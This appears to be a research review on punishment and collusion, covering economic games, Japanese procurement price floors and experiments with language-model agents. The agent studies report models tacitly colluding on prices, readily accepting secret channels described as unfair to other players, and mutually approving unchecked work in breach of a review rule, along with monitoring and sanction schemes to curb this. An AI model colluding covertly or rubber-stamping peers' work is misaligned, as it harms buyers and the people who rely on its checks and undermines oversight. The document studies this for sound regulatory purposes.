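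In their public goods game, five agents can each contribute 1 token. The game triples the contributions and shares them equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own token and loses 0.4. If each of the other four agents would fine a free rider, an agent does better by contributing as long as each fine exceeds 0.1. In simulations, the agents cooperated fully when the fine was at least 0.3, even when fining cost the punisher as much as 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if fining cost the punisher no more than 0.4.

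Tang and colleagues don't report a run with punishment switched off. In their closest test, they replaced the trained predictor with a random network, so agents fined each other arbitrarily.

| Game | Total reward, trained predictor | Total reward, random predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Coin collecting | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Snow clearing | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunting | 19.0 | 0.01 |
| Berry foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

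Badly aimed punishment was ruinous, consistent with the evidence from Herrmann and colleagues. The results are weaker evidence that selfish agents will give up reward to punish, because these agents never choose whether to punish. A formula sets the fine, and the agents learn only their other moves. When Tang and colleagues gave standard learning agents a plain punishment action and let them decide when to use it, the agents often failed to cooperate. Removing the action from those agents might have done them very little harm.

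Language models have also played public goods games. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let them choose repeatedly between a group whose members could sanction each other and one whose members could not. Some models reached and sustained high contributions, while others' contributions fluctuated or declined. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated less than some ordinary chat models. Because the agents chose their own group, a difference between the two groups may partly reflect who joined them. The models are also old by now, and it is hard to say how far the result applies to current ones.

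### The same fine in a cartel

Tang and colleagues' predictor makes it hard to keep useful punishments while removing the rest, because it counts a move as defection if it hurts the agent doing the judging. If the two sellers from the first section used it, the predictor would learn to label low prices as defection, since a rival's low price cuts a seller's profit from 10 to 1, and the sellers would fine each other for undercutting. A fine of 7 would be enough to make both charge the high price, however impatient they were. A seller that undercut a high price would earn 16 − 7 = 9 instead of the 10 from matching it, and a seller that matched a low price would earn 4 − 7 = −3 instead of the 1 from charging the high price.

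The public goods game can become a cartel if each contributed token also costs people outside the group h tokens. The players' own payoffs stay the same, so selfish players would contribute and punish as before. Each contributed token earns the group a net 1.6 − 1 = 0.6 tokens, so their cooperation does more harm than good only if h is above 0.6.

Based on the partners' last period, removing punishment lowers contributions by 15 tokens per player, or 60 in total. The group loses 36 tokens, ignoring what it saves on punishment, and outsiders gain 60h. The ban therefore produces a net loss of 36 tokens if h = 0 and a net gain of 24 if h = 1. A regulator who observed only the group could not tell these cases apart.

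Fehr and Gächter's own examples raise the same question. They cite British miners who shut strike breakers out of football teams, bands and choirs during the 1984 strike, and workers on piece rates who punished colleagues for exceeding an informal production quota. The strike and the quota are both public goods for the workers, but punishment that enforces the quota holds output down, much as a cartel's would, and the employer bears at least some of the cost.

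A blanket ban on dedicated punishments may even damage a commons more than a cartel. The two sellers in the first section kept colluding after the regulator disabled their button, because they could still start a price war. The students could only stop contributing, which punished everyone in the group. Many did, and cooperation collapsed. No experiment described here compares the two cases under the same rules, and a price war might also be too blunt a punishment for a cartel with many members. Still, a regulator should not assume that a ban will hurt the cartel more.

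### Bans that depend on the target

A narrower rule could forbid only the punishment of cooperators. In the student experiment, this might mean blocking points against anyone who contributed at least the group's average. This would remove much of the punishment that Herrmann and colleagues observed, with little loss of useful deterrence. It would not stop a cartel from punishing a firm that undercuts the others, because that firm contributes least to the cartel's shared project. A ban on revenge against punishers would not stop cartels either, because it would make punishment safer in cartels as well as in groups whose cooperation is useful.

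To separate useful punishment from collusive punishment, the rule has to judge the target's action by its effect on outsiders. This is sometimes easy. For example, an operator could let programs penalise each other for flooding a shared network but not for cutting prices. It is harder in fishing, where boat owners who fine each other for landing too much fish protect the stock but also keep the price of fish up. A regulator could permit fines only for catches above the level that the stock can sustain, but it would need to estimate that level, and the owners would have an interest in a low estimate. The output cap of 40 in the section on formal models has the same problem. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents avoided it because the simulation gave them information about which punishments were just.

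### Leaving punishment to an authority

The other reply is to move the power to punish from the members to a central enforcer, like the intervention device in the first section's communication network. In the students' game, a player gains 0.6 by keeping a token. If an authority charged 0.7 for every token a player kept, even a selfish player would contribute all 20. Enforcement wouldn't depend on players getting angry, and they couldn't use the fine for revenge. If everyone complied, the authority would collect no fines and would only have to pay for checking contributions.

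Members still have to pay for the checking, and each would prefer the others to pay. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe one arrangement in which members pay into a fund for fines before the game begins, which shows who won't support enforcement before anyone free rides. They also warn that agents in a peer-to-peer network may not agree on an enforcer they all trust, or may interact too quickly for an enforcer to keep up.

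Even with a central enforcer, someone must decide whose cooperation deserves support. A cartel would welcome an authority that fined undercutting, and firms do ask for this kind of help. Quebec, for example, set its floor on petrol prices after independent retailers lobbied for it. Central enforcement gives the decision to someone who can take outsiders into account, which members who punish each other have no reason to do.

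Contributions in the student experiment fell in the first period without punishment, so an authority that plans to replace peer punishment with its own fines should have them working before it stops members from punishing each other.

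## Language-model agents with restricted tools, memory or incentives

A language model can set prices without the long training that a Q-learning program needs. A firm describes the task in ordinary words, and the model outputs its reasoning and a price. Because the agent writes down its plans, researchers can check them for signs of expected retaliation and edit them to see whether its prices change.

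### Price wars in the agents' plans

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on GPT-4, a 2023 model, into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. The agents set prices for 300 periods. Each saw the prices of the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and kept written plans from one period to the next. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and could not message each other.

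Prices soon rose above the competitive level, but the size of the increase depended on how the instructions were worded. One version repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. In 21 runs of each, the profit-first wording led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

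Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

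The agents' actual retaliation looks weak. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one period, an agent with the profit-first instructions charged about 0.01 less in the next, and an agent with the other instructions charged about 0.002 less. In this market, a seller that undercut the monopoly price for one period and then returned to it would gain nearly three times what it would lose from the larger of these reactions. The retaliation estimates come from ordinary price movements, though, and the agents might have reacted more sharply to a forced price cut like those in the Q-learning experiments.

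*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit-first wording again led to higher prices, though mostly well below the monopoly level. But agents given the other wording responded about twice as strongly to a rival's price, so the strength of retaliation doesn't explain which agents charged more.

An agent may keep its price high because it expects a price war that its rival would never start. Fish and colleagues regard it as an open question what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars. If the expectation comes from text about human businesses, a rule that makes retaliation impossible might have little effect until someone tells the agents about it.

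### Secret tools

Pricing agents can collude without private messages, but in other games a private channel makes a large difference. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, the source of the earlier *Liar's Bar* example, also measured how readily agents accept the means to collude. In each of two four-player games, an agent could accept a secret tool and choose a partner, who also had to agree. The tool was either a private channel or strategic advice that only the pair received. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and agents could refuse it without penalty.

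Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the offer no longer described the tool as unfair or directed against others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were similarly sensitive to the wording.

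Warnings worked better on larger models. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models' acceptance rates fell to between 0% and 16%, but three of the four small models still accepted 55% to 100% of the time. A further warning about possible disqualification or lost points lowered those three models' rates to between 33% and 65%, but raised Mixtral-8×7B's acceptance of the strategic advice from zero to about half the time. The models were only warned, so the results don't show how they would respond to penalties they had experienced.

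The second game was a version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game described earlier, with a beam that freezes an adjacent player for five steps. After two players got a secret tool, the other two almost stopped cleaning and firing the beam. Their scores levelled off, while the two with the tool kept earning. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, equality was 0.94 without secret tools, 0.67 with the channel and 0.79 with the advice. Only small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played these games.

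The comparison suggests that withholding the channel protects the other players. We can learn less from it about punishment, because the beam was available both with and without the secret tools. Disabling the beam would stop the partners from freezing the others, but it would also stop the others from retaliating, and we can't tell from the experiment which effect would be larger.

### Written and enforced rules

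The secret-tool experiment tested what agents accepted when the offer came with a warning. It matters more to a platform operator whether a rule changes what agents do over many rounds when breaking it is profitable.

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, found that language models could divide a market without being told to. In their Cournot game, two firms choose how much of each of two goods to produce. One firm makes the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. Competing firms would each sell both goods, but the agents tended to specialise, each leaving most of one market to the other.

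*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this game to compare three conditions, with 90 runs of each: no rule against collusion, a written prohibition in the agents' instructions, and a set of enforced rules. Under the enforced rules, a program checked the firms' outputs for signs of collusion, such as specialisation or simultaneous changes. It could warn a firm, fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (with a minimum of $200), or suspend it from the market. Firms could work their way back to good standing.

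The study graded each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe).

| Condition | Average tier | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six combinations of models. The written prohibition helped with Grok-4 Fast, whose average fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini the average rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The prohibition may have worked poorly because making more of the good a firm produces cheaply looks like ordinary business, so an agent may not connect it with a ban on dividing the market.

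The fines were larger than the gain from collusion. In Lin and colleagues' market, where each good's price is 100 minus half of its total output, each firm earns about 1,444 per round under competition and 1,800 if each sells only the good that is cheaper for it to make. Collusion therefore adds about 356 per round, while the smallest fine was 630. A firm that expected this fine in at least 57% of collusive rounds would earn more by competing.

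However, the tiers measure only how output is divided, not how much buyers pay. We can calculate prices for several outcomes of the same game:

| Outcome | Prices of the two goods | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 63.3 and 63.3 | 0 |
| Each firm sells 60 units of its cheaper good | 70 and 70 | 4 |
| Each firm sells 30 units of each good | 70 and 70 | 0 |
| One firm is suspended and the other maximises profit | At least 70 and 75 | Not graded |

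In the third row, both firms earn more than under competition and buyers pay as much as if the firms had divided the market, yet the run counts as tier 0. The enforcement program had a separate signal for outputs that stay too similar, which might catch this case, but if it didn't, the average tier would not show the failure. Total profits were about 16% lower than with no rule. This is consistent with less collusion, but the fines also lowered profits.

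Suspension, the harshest sanction (last row), forces a firm's output to zero. This removes nearly all of the firm's actions in the market, including competing, and in a two-firm market it gives the other firm a temporary monopoly. The program suspended firms only 12 times, against 427 fines and 303 warnings, so the results provide very little evidence about the effect of removing actions. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice every round about their status and how to improve it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of these notices from the effect of the fines.

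Garra tested penalties without explaining them to the agents. In the pricing game, a program reduced each seller's reported profit by φ × X, where X was the seller's accumulated overcharge and φ was the probability of detection, which rose with market prices. If φ was 0.1 and X was 40, the seller lost 4. This imitates the damages a cartel member might expect to pay in court. The agents saw only their lower profits, and a search of their plans found no clear sign that they recognised a regulator.

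Garra's collusion index, which is based on prices instead of profits, was 0.57 with the profit-first wording and no regulator. A written warning that the market was monitored reduced it to 0.24, and expected damages reduced it to 0.08. Each condition had only seven runs, and three of the seven with damages still ended above the competitive price.

Expected damages make collusion less profitable but leave every price available, including the low prices that sellers could use to punish each other. Suppose a regulator charged each of the two sellers from the first section 3 per month for setting the high price. Each would earn 7 from colluding instead of 10, and the critical discount factor would rise from 0.5 to (16 − 7)/(16 − 4) = 0.75. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether a price cut is retaliation, but it does have to know the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the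 simulated demand.

Garra also added a third seller that set its prices at random around the old competitive level. Prices were then below the new competitive benchmark under both versions of the instructions. A price war can't deter a seller that ignores its rivals' prices, so the third seller may have made collusion hard to maintain. But it also took customers from the other two, as any new competitor would, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

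### Collusion that outlasted its reward

The rules and penalties in these experiments applied from the start, but an operator may discover collusion only after it has formed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what stops it at that stage.

Cahyono took this game from a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues. Two agents repeatedly check code for bugs and judge each other's work. A rule lets an agent accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete record of it. The records run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but a message can hold only 200, so the rule effectively requires the agents to reject everything. Yet an agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether its partner did the work properly, and accepting usually earns them. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept anyway. The outsider here is whoever relies on the checks.

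After a pair of agents had colluded twice, Cahyono saved their history and resumed it several times, making one change each time. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
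| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
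| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start collusion but not to continue it. The penalty was also fairly weak, because it cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance and so left an agent no worse off than if it had wrongly rejected good work. A larger penalty might have been more effective. Garra's unexplained penalty seems to have worked better, perhaps because Garra's pricing agents had 300 periods to notice their lower profits, while Cahyono's agents had four episodes.

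Deleting part of the agents' memory usually did not stop collusion, which continued to some extent in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on the chat and the recorded reasons, but DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part was deleted. An operator that deletes only message logs could therefore stop one model from colluding and have no effect on another.

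The threat of rejection does not seem to be why the agents in these pairs accepted each other's work. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy that had no memory of the game. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted its partner's work, but the remaining agent still accepted the newcomer's in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If acceptance had depended on a threat to reject in return, one would expect the remaining agent to start rejecting too. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often than before, but they mostly continued to treat summaries as good enough, as they had learned to do.

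When the reward continued, collusion often returned soon after one agent was replaced. Within five episodes, it had formed again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 with Gemini, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. With DeepSeek, it formed in every run, whether one or both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent used a different model. Since some pairs of new agents colluded, agents whose memory is completely wiped can learn to collude again if they still have the incentive.

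In a final test, Cahyono removed the message limit, told the agents that they could now send complete records, and made one agent's work faulty. Collusion stopped almost entirely and at once, without a penalty or a monitor. The agent's partner accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents without memory never accepted it.

The message limit was itself an action restriction. It prevented the agents from sending the evidence that the rule required, so they could earn the reward for accepting only by breaking the rule. Lifting the limit solved the problem, whereas adding a penalty mostly didn't. It is unclear how often lifting restrictions would help elsewhere, because sellers with an incentive to overcharge are not breaking a rule they can't follow. Cahyono also tried the method in two market games, but fresh agents there did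 not start out competing, so continued collusion would have looked the same as their normal behavior.

### Capability sanctions

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes responding to detected collusion with "capability sanctions", which reduce what an agent can do. A platform could close an agent's communication channels, shorten its planning horizon, or cut off its access to shared memory or certain tools. It could also exclude the agent from valuable transactions, suspend it, or ban it permanently. The measures could become harsher after repeated violations.

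These are mostly proposals. The experiment that Idowu and colleagues describe in most detail is a 2024 Q-learning study in which Chica and colleagues penalised prices above the market average without changing the agents' capabilities. For language models, the studies in this section offer some indirect evidence.

| Proposed measure | Closest test with language models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
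| Close communication channels | *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* compared games with and without a private channel | Rewards were more equal without the channel |
| Remove memory | Cahyono deleted the agents' own records | A full wipe ended collusion while no reward was on offer; partial deletion usually didn't |
| Suspend the agent | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues included suspension among their sanctions | Collusion fell, but the program mostly used warnings and fines |
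| Shorten the planning horizon | Fish and colleagues told pricing agents to discount the future | Prices still ended up above the competitive level |
| Withdraw a tool after misuse | None | Unknown |

There is a little more evidence about restricting communication. Cahyono cites a 2025 study by Kushal Agrawal and colleagues in which monitoring combined with limits on messages reduced coordination in simulated auctions. But the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied still charged too much even though they had no way to communicate with each other.

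Shortening an agent's planning horizon should, in theory, work like lowering its discount factor, but it would also give the agent less reason to build a reputation or invest in a useful partnership. When Fish and colleagues instructed their agents to discount the future, the agents still charged more than the competitive price. That instruction was another written rule, however, and none of these studies tested a technical limit on how far ahead an agent plans.

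Idowu and colleagues point out that sanctions require identifying the responsible agent, which is difficult if coordination emerges from the behavior of several. A developer can also make a small change to a sanctioned model and deploy it as a new one. Cahyono's results suggest that if the developer replaces the model but keeps its stored memory, the replacement may continue where the old agent stopped. Sanctions that are too broad could also discourage agents from cooperating in useful ways.

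None of these studies disables punishment and leaves everything else unchanged. This would be easiest to try in Cleanup, where the beam is a separate action that the designer can switch off. In a pricing game, a platform could reject any price cut that an agent makes soon after its rival's, and the experimenter could tell only half of the agents about the rule. If only the informed agents began to undercut, then the expectation of a price war had been keeping prices high. If neither group did, something else was probably keeping prices high, as with many of the Q-learning programs. The test would also need new agents that start under the same rule, to avoid the problem that Cahyono had in the market games.

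## Price floors in Japanese public procurement

Between 2009 and 2014, six cities in Ibaraki prefecture, near Tokyo, began setting minimum prices for public works contracts because they worried that very low bidders would do poor work. The minimums also unintentionally limited the price wars that cartels can use to punish members who undercut them. Chassang and Ortner (2019) used the change to test whether limiting price wars weakens cartels. Their study is probably the most direct field test of the idea.

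The cities award contracts by first-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and the city pays it what it bid. Each auction has a reserve price, the most the city will pay, which engineers calculate from costs such as materials and labour. If an auction also has a minimum price, the city discards any bid below it.

As in the first section's example, such a floor makes a price war milder but leaves undercutting profitable. In a price war, a firm that can do the work for less than the floor still wins some contracts at a profit. A firm can take a contract from the cartel's agreed winner by bidding slightly less, and the floor rarely prevents this because such bids are usually well above it.

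### What a cartel can enforce

In the model that Chassang and Ortner use, cartel members know each other's costs and can pay each other, for example through subcontracts. The cartel gives each contract to the cheapest firm and has at least one other firm bid just above it. It can enforce a winning bid b above the floor if

sum of (b − c_i) over the losing bidders with costs below b ≤ δ(V − W).

Firm i's cost is c_i, so b − c_i is what it could earn by slightly undercutting the winner. V is the total value of the members' future profits if collusion continues, and W is the total if each member instead gets the worst future that the cartel can credibly impose on it. The left side is the total gain from deviating, and the right side is the discounted surplus that the cartel can put at risk. The same comparison gives the critical discount factor, but here only the cartel's totals matter, because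 members with more to lose can pay those with more to gain from deviating.

Suppose three firms bid for one contract a month. Their costs are 60, 70 and 80, assigned at random each month. The reserve price is 100, and δ is 0.5 to keep the numbers small. In a price war, all three firms bid 60, and the firm with that cost wins.

Without a floor, the winner of a price war earns nothing, so W = 0. If the cartel's winning bid is 90, the winner earns 30 a month, so V = 30/(1 − 0.5) = 60 and the surplus at risk is 30. The two losers could gain 20 and 10 by undercutting, a total of 30, so the condition just holds. Each firm's share of the surplus at risk is 10, which isn't enough to deter the firm that could gain 20, so the winner pays it another 10. At a bid of 91, the condition fails because the losers could gain a total of 32 and the surplus at risk is only 31.

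Now the city sets a floor of 65. The winner of a price war earns 5 a month, so W rises to 5/0.5 = 10. If V stayed at 60, the surplus at risk would be 25 and the highest enforceable bid would be 87.5. But a lower bid also makes future collusion less valuable, which reduces the surplus further. The highest enforceable bid is therefore 85, where the temptation and the surplus are both 20.

| Minimum price | Surplus at risk | Highest collusive bid | Bid under competition |
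|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| 65 | 20 | 85 | 70 |
| 70 | 10 | 80 | 70 |

Petrol stations in Quebec seem to have used longer price wars to get around their price floor. Longer price wars would not help this cartel, because W is already calculated using the worst credible punishment, including one that never ends.

### A test that separates cartels from competitors

The test relies on the last column of the table. Competing firms bid 70 with or without these floors, because the cheapest firm only has to beat the second-cheapest. More generally, if firms know each other's costs, a floor raises competitive bids that would have been below it and doesn't change the others. If they don't know each other's costs, some firms that would have bid slightly above the floor bid exactly at it instead, and the bids that remain above the floor are higher on average.

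Under competition, introducing a price floor should leave winning bids above the floor unchanged or raise them. If a cartel is holding prices as high as it can enforce, a low floor should make those bids fall. A fall would be evidence both that the firms were colluding and that the threat of punishment had been limiting how much they could charge.

### Fourteen cities

Chassang and Ortner collected 10,533 auctions from 14 Ibaraki cities between 2007 and 2016. For each of the six cities that introduced a floor, they picked two cities with similar population and density that made no change around that time, and measured how much more winning bids changed in the city with the new floor than in the two comparison cities. They expressed every bid as a percentage of the reserve price to make projects of different sizes comparable.

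There was reason to suspect collusion from the start, since the auctions had saved the cities only 7.5% compared with paying the reserve price. The small saving could also mean that the engineers' estimates were very accurate.

The study could observe minimum prices in only one of these cities, Tsuchiura, where they ranged from 75% to 85% of the reserve price. The main analysis therefore covers winning bids above 80%. Across the six cities, these bids fell by 2.1 percentage points on average after the floor took effect. If the floor had no effect, the chance of a result this large would be about 1.6%. In Tsuchiura the bids fell by 2.6 points, mostly at the lower end of the range, where the 20th percentile dropped by 8.4 points while the 80th hardly changed.

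The effect on what the cities paid overall is less certain. The average of all winning bids fell by 1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results also varied a lot between cities.

| City | Change in all winning bids (points) | Change in winning bids above 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inashiki | −4.0 | −3.2 |
| Toride | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Hitachiomiya | −2.1 | −0.8 |
| Tsuchiura | −0.8 | −2.6 |
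| Tsukubamirai | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Tsukuba | +4.6 | +1.4 |

The result is sensitive to the 80% cutoff. When Chassang and Ortner counted only winning bids above 82%, the average fall shrank to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. A floor above 80% could also lower the measured average artificially, by raising some bids from just below the cutoff to just above it. However, only 1.2% of Tsuchiura's auctions with a floor ended exactly at the floor, so this effect probably explains little of the fall there.

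### Frequent bidders and newcomers

A different explanation is that news of the minimum prices attracted more bidders, which would lower bids even in a competitive market. To rule this out, Chassang and Ortner compared firms that bid regularly, and so could belong to a cartel, with occasional entrants.

Their model implies that a cartel bids aggressively against an outsider to discourage others from entering. An outsider then wins only at its own cost or at the floor. Its winning bids above the floor depend on its costs, not on how well the cartel disciplines its members, so introducing a floor shouldn't change those bids. Extra competition, by contrast, should lower everyone's bids.

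The study counted a firm as a frequent bidder if it was among the 35% of winners that won most often. Above the 80% cutoff, frequent bidders' winning bids fell by about 2.4 points, while other firms' fell by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The gap between the two groups persisted at the 82% cutoff, which makes it better evidence of collusion than the average fall. But the gap came from three cities, Tsuchiura, Inashiki and Tsukuba. In the other three, frequent bidders' bids fell no more than those of entrants.

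More firms did bid after the change. Tsuchiura's auctions had 3.8 bidders on average, and the floor added about 0.5, with entrants making up roughly half of the increase. In a simple before-and-after comparison for that city, winning bids fell by 1.6 points, or by 1.0 after Chassang and Ortner controlled for the number of bidders. Weaker punishment may have drawn in some of the new bidders. A cartel has to keep its members out of auctions when it isn't their turn, and it can do so by threatening to bid as low as an uninvited member's cost, which would leave that member no profit. A floor also weakens this threat because it limits how low the cartel can bid.

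This control over who bids also helps explain how a large group could collude. By the broader measure, Tsuchiura had 82 frequent bidders. If all of them bid for every contract, their combined temptation to cheat would be far too large for collusion to last. With three or four bidders per auction, it can be small enough. Large construction cartels do exist. In 2008, British authorities brought a case against 112 construction firms, and at least 80 admitted rigging bids.

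### Where to put the floor

Chassang and Ortner recommend setting the floor at the bottom of the observed distribution of winning bids. A floor at that level blocks no winning bid if the firms are competing, and it may weaken their punishments if they are colluding. The buyer can set it without estimating costs or knowing whether the firms are colluding, whereas the output cap in the section on formal models required knowing both demand and costs.

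The rule guarantees only that the buyer will do no worse than with no floor. In the three-firm example, the cartel wins every contract at 90, so the rule would set the floor at 90 and the city would keep paying 90. A floor of 70 would have lowered the price to 80. The rule works better when costs vary from contract to contract, because the lowest winning bids are then well below the usual ones. The buyer should adjust the floor if costs change over time, and lower it if many bids are at the floor.

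A higher floor blocks more low bids, and the city pays more whenever those bids would have won. Chassang and Ortner simulated auctions to see how quickly this can outweigh the benefit, with floors between 75% and 80% of the reserve price and a range of assumptions about costs, patience and entry. Winning bids above the floor always fell. The average of all winning bids changed by between −11% and +11%, and whether it rose or fell depended largely on where the floor was set, even within that narrow range.

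Tsukuba may be a real example. Its average winning bid rose by 4.6 points, although bids in the middle of the distribution fell. Chassang and Ortner think the city set a higher floor than Tsuchiura did, but they could not observe Tsukuba's floor.

Chassang and Ortner expect a fixed floor to work better than one that depends on the bids. Some Italian auctions use a bid-dependent floor, for example a percentile of the bids. A cartel can lower such a floor by coordinating on low bids, which restores much of its power to punish.

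This advice conflicts with an older theory of bidding cartels by Preston McAfee and John McMillan, in which the buyer should respond to collusion by lowering the reserve price. That theory assumes that cartel members can make binding agreements. When they have to rely on threats instead, guaranteeing firms some profit can save the buyer money, and pushing their profits lower may help the cartel.

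### Price limits without a cartel

Laboratory evidence complicates the test, because a price floor may lower prices even when nobody fears punishment. *Price floors and competition* (Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which people competed on price with floors of different heights. According to traditional theory, a higher floor should raise profits because it rules out the lowest prices. Instead, profits fell when there were two competitors, but not when there were four.

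One reason may be that sellers have little to gain from keeping prices low when there is no floor. Suppose two sellers have no costs and compete for a single sale. At a price near zero they earn almost nothing, so either can try a high price at almost no risk. With a floor of 10, each earns 5 on average if both charge the floor, and either would lose that by charging more. In the 2002 version of the paper, Dufwenberg and colleagues found that a model of players who make errors explained some but not all of the results.

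If construction firms behave like these players, a price floor could lower bids even in a competitive market, which the test assumes cannot happen. This is probably not the main explanation, because the Japanese auctions averaged nearly four bidders and the laboratory effect was absent with four. It also doesn't readily explain why frequent bidders' prices fell more than entrants' prices.

A price limit can also help firms collude by suggesting a price. Sellers who collude without talking to each other have to settle on one of many possible high prices, and a number that stands out, which economists call a focal point, makes this easier. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, looked for this effect in American credit cards, whose interest rates many states capped in the 1980s. If lenders compete, a cap above the competitive rate shouldn't affect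 what they charge. A lender charging exactly the cap could have costs that would justify an even higher rate, or it could be colluding, so the study used a statistical model to distinguish the two cases. It found that collusion at caps above the competitive rate was common in the early 1980s and became harder to sustain as the market became national.

The working-paper version, *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, reports that well over half the lenders charged exactly their state's cap. Collusion was more likely where a few lenders dominated the market, and less likely where the cap was higher. This fits the theory of focal points, since lenders gain more by undercutting a very high rate, which would make collusion at that rate harder to sustain.

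The caps removed only high prices and didn't limit punishment, so they could help lenders choose a price without making that price harder to enforce. A floor could also be a focal point, but an unattractive one for a procurement cartel, because it is the lowest price the members can get. Few Tsuchiura auctions ended exactly at the floor, which suggests that firms didn't converge on it. Sellers might be happy to converge on a floor that is well above the competitive price.

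### Making cheating harder to see

Chassang and Ortner, with Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi, later studied a reform that made deviations harder to detect without limiting punishment. *Scoring and Cartel Discipline in Procurement Auctions* (Ortner et al., 2025) examines construction auctions run by Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation. Until 2005, the ministry awarded nearly all contracts to the lowest bidder. It then gradually switched to scoring auctions, in which engineers grade each firm's proposal and the firm with the highest ratio of points to price wins. A proposal that only meets the requirements gets 100 points.

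Suppose a cartel has chosen firm A to win. A bids 95 and firm B bids 96, and both submit standard proposals worth 100 points, so A wins with a score of 100/95 = 1.053 against 100/96 = 1.042. But B can stick to the agreed price and write a better proposal. If it gets 105 points, its score is 105/96 = 1.094 and it wins. The ministry publishes prices and points but not proposals, so the other members can't tell whether B cheated or the engineers were generous. To discourage cheating, the cartel has to penalise high marks even when nobody cheated, and these penalties cost it money.

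Winning bids fell under scoring, whereas if firms were competing, scoring should have raised prices, because firms would offer better work and charge for it. For projects above 200 million yen, winning bids averaged 96% of the reserve price in price-only auctions and 88% in scoring auctions. The ministry was also opening its auctions to more bidders in these years, but most of these large auctions were already open. After allowing for the firm, the type of project and the date, Ortner and colleagues found that winning bids were about 2 points lower in scoring auctions.

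Bids also fell in auctions that still used price alone. A firm whose recent auctions had all used scoring won price-only contracts at bids 1.6 to 2.8 points lower than if none had. Cheating was no harder to detect in those price-only auctions, so Ortner and colleagues infer that cartel members expected less profit from future collusion and therefore had less to lose by cheating.

The ministry put some projects out to tender every year. In price-only auctions for these projects, a firm that narrowly won was about 51 percentage points more likely to be the previous year's winner than a firm that narrowly lost, which suggests that the cartels were reserving projects for the incumbent. In scoring auctions, the incumbent was still much more likely to have the lowest price in a close contest, but no more likely to have the best score. The firms apparently kept arranging prices, but the engineers'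 marks disrupted the planned outcome.

Scoring seems to have worked better where the marks were less predictable. For project types whose marks had a standard deviation 6 points higher, winning bids fell by about 3.6 points more. The firms that had faced the lowest bids before the reform were probably competing. Among them, scoring seems to have raised winning bids by about 4 points, as the theory predicts, but the estimate is imprecise.

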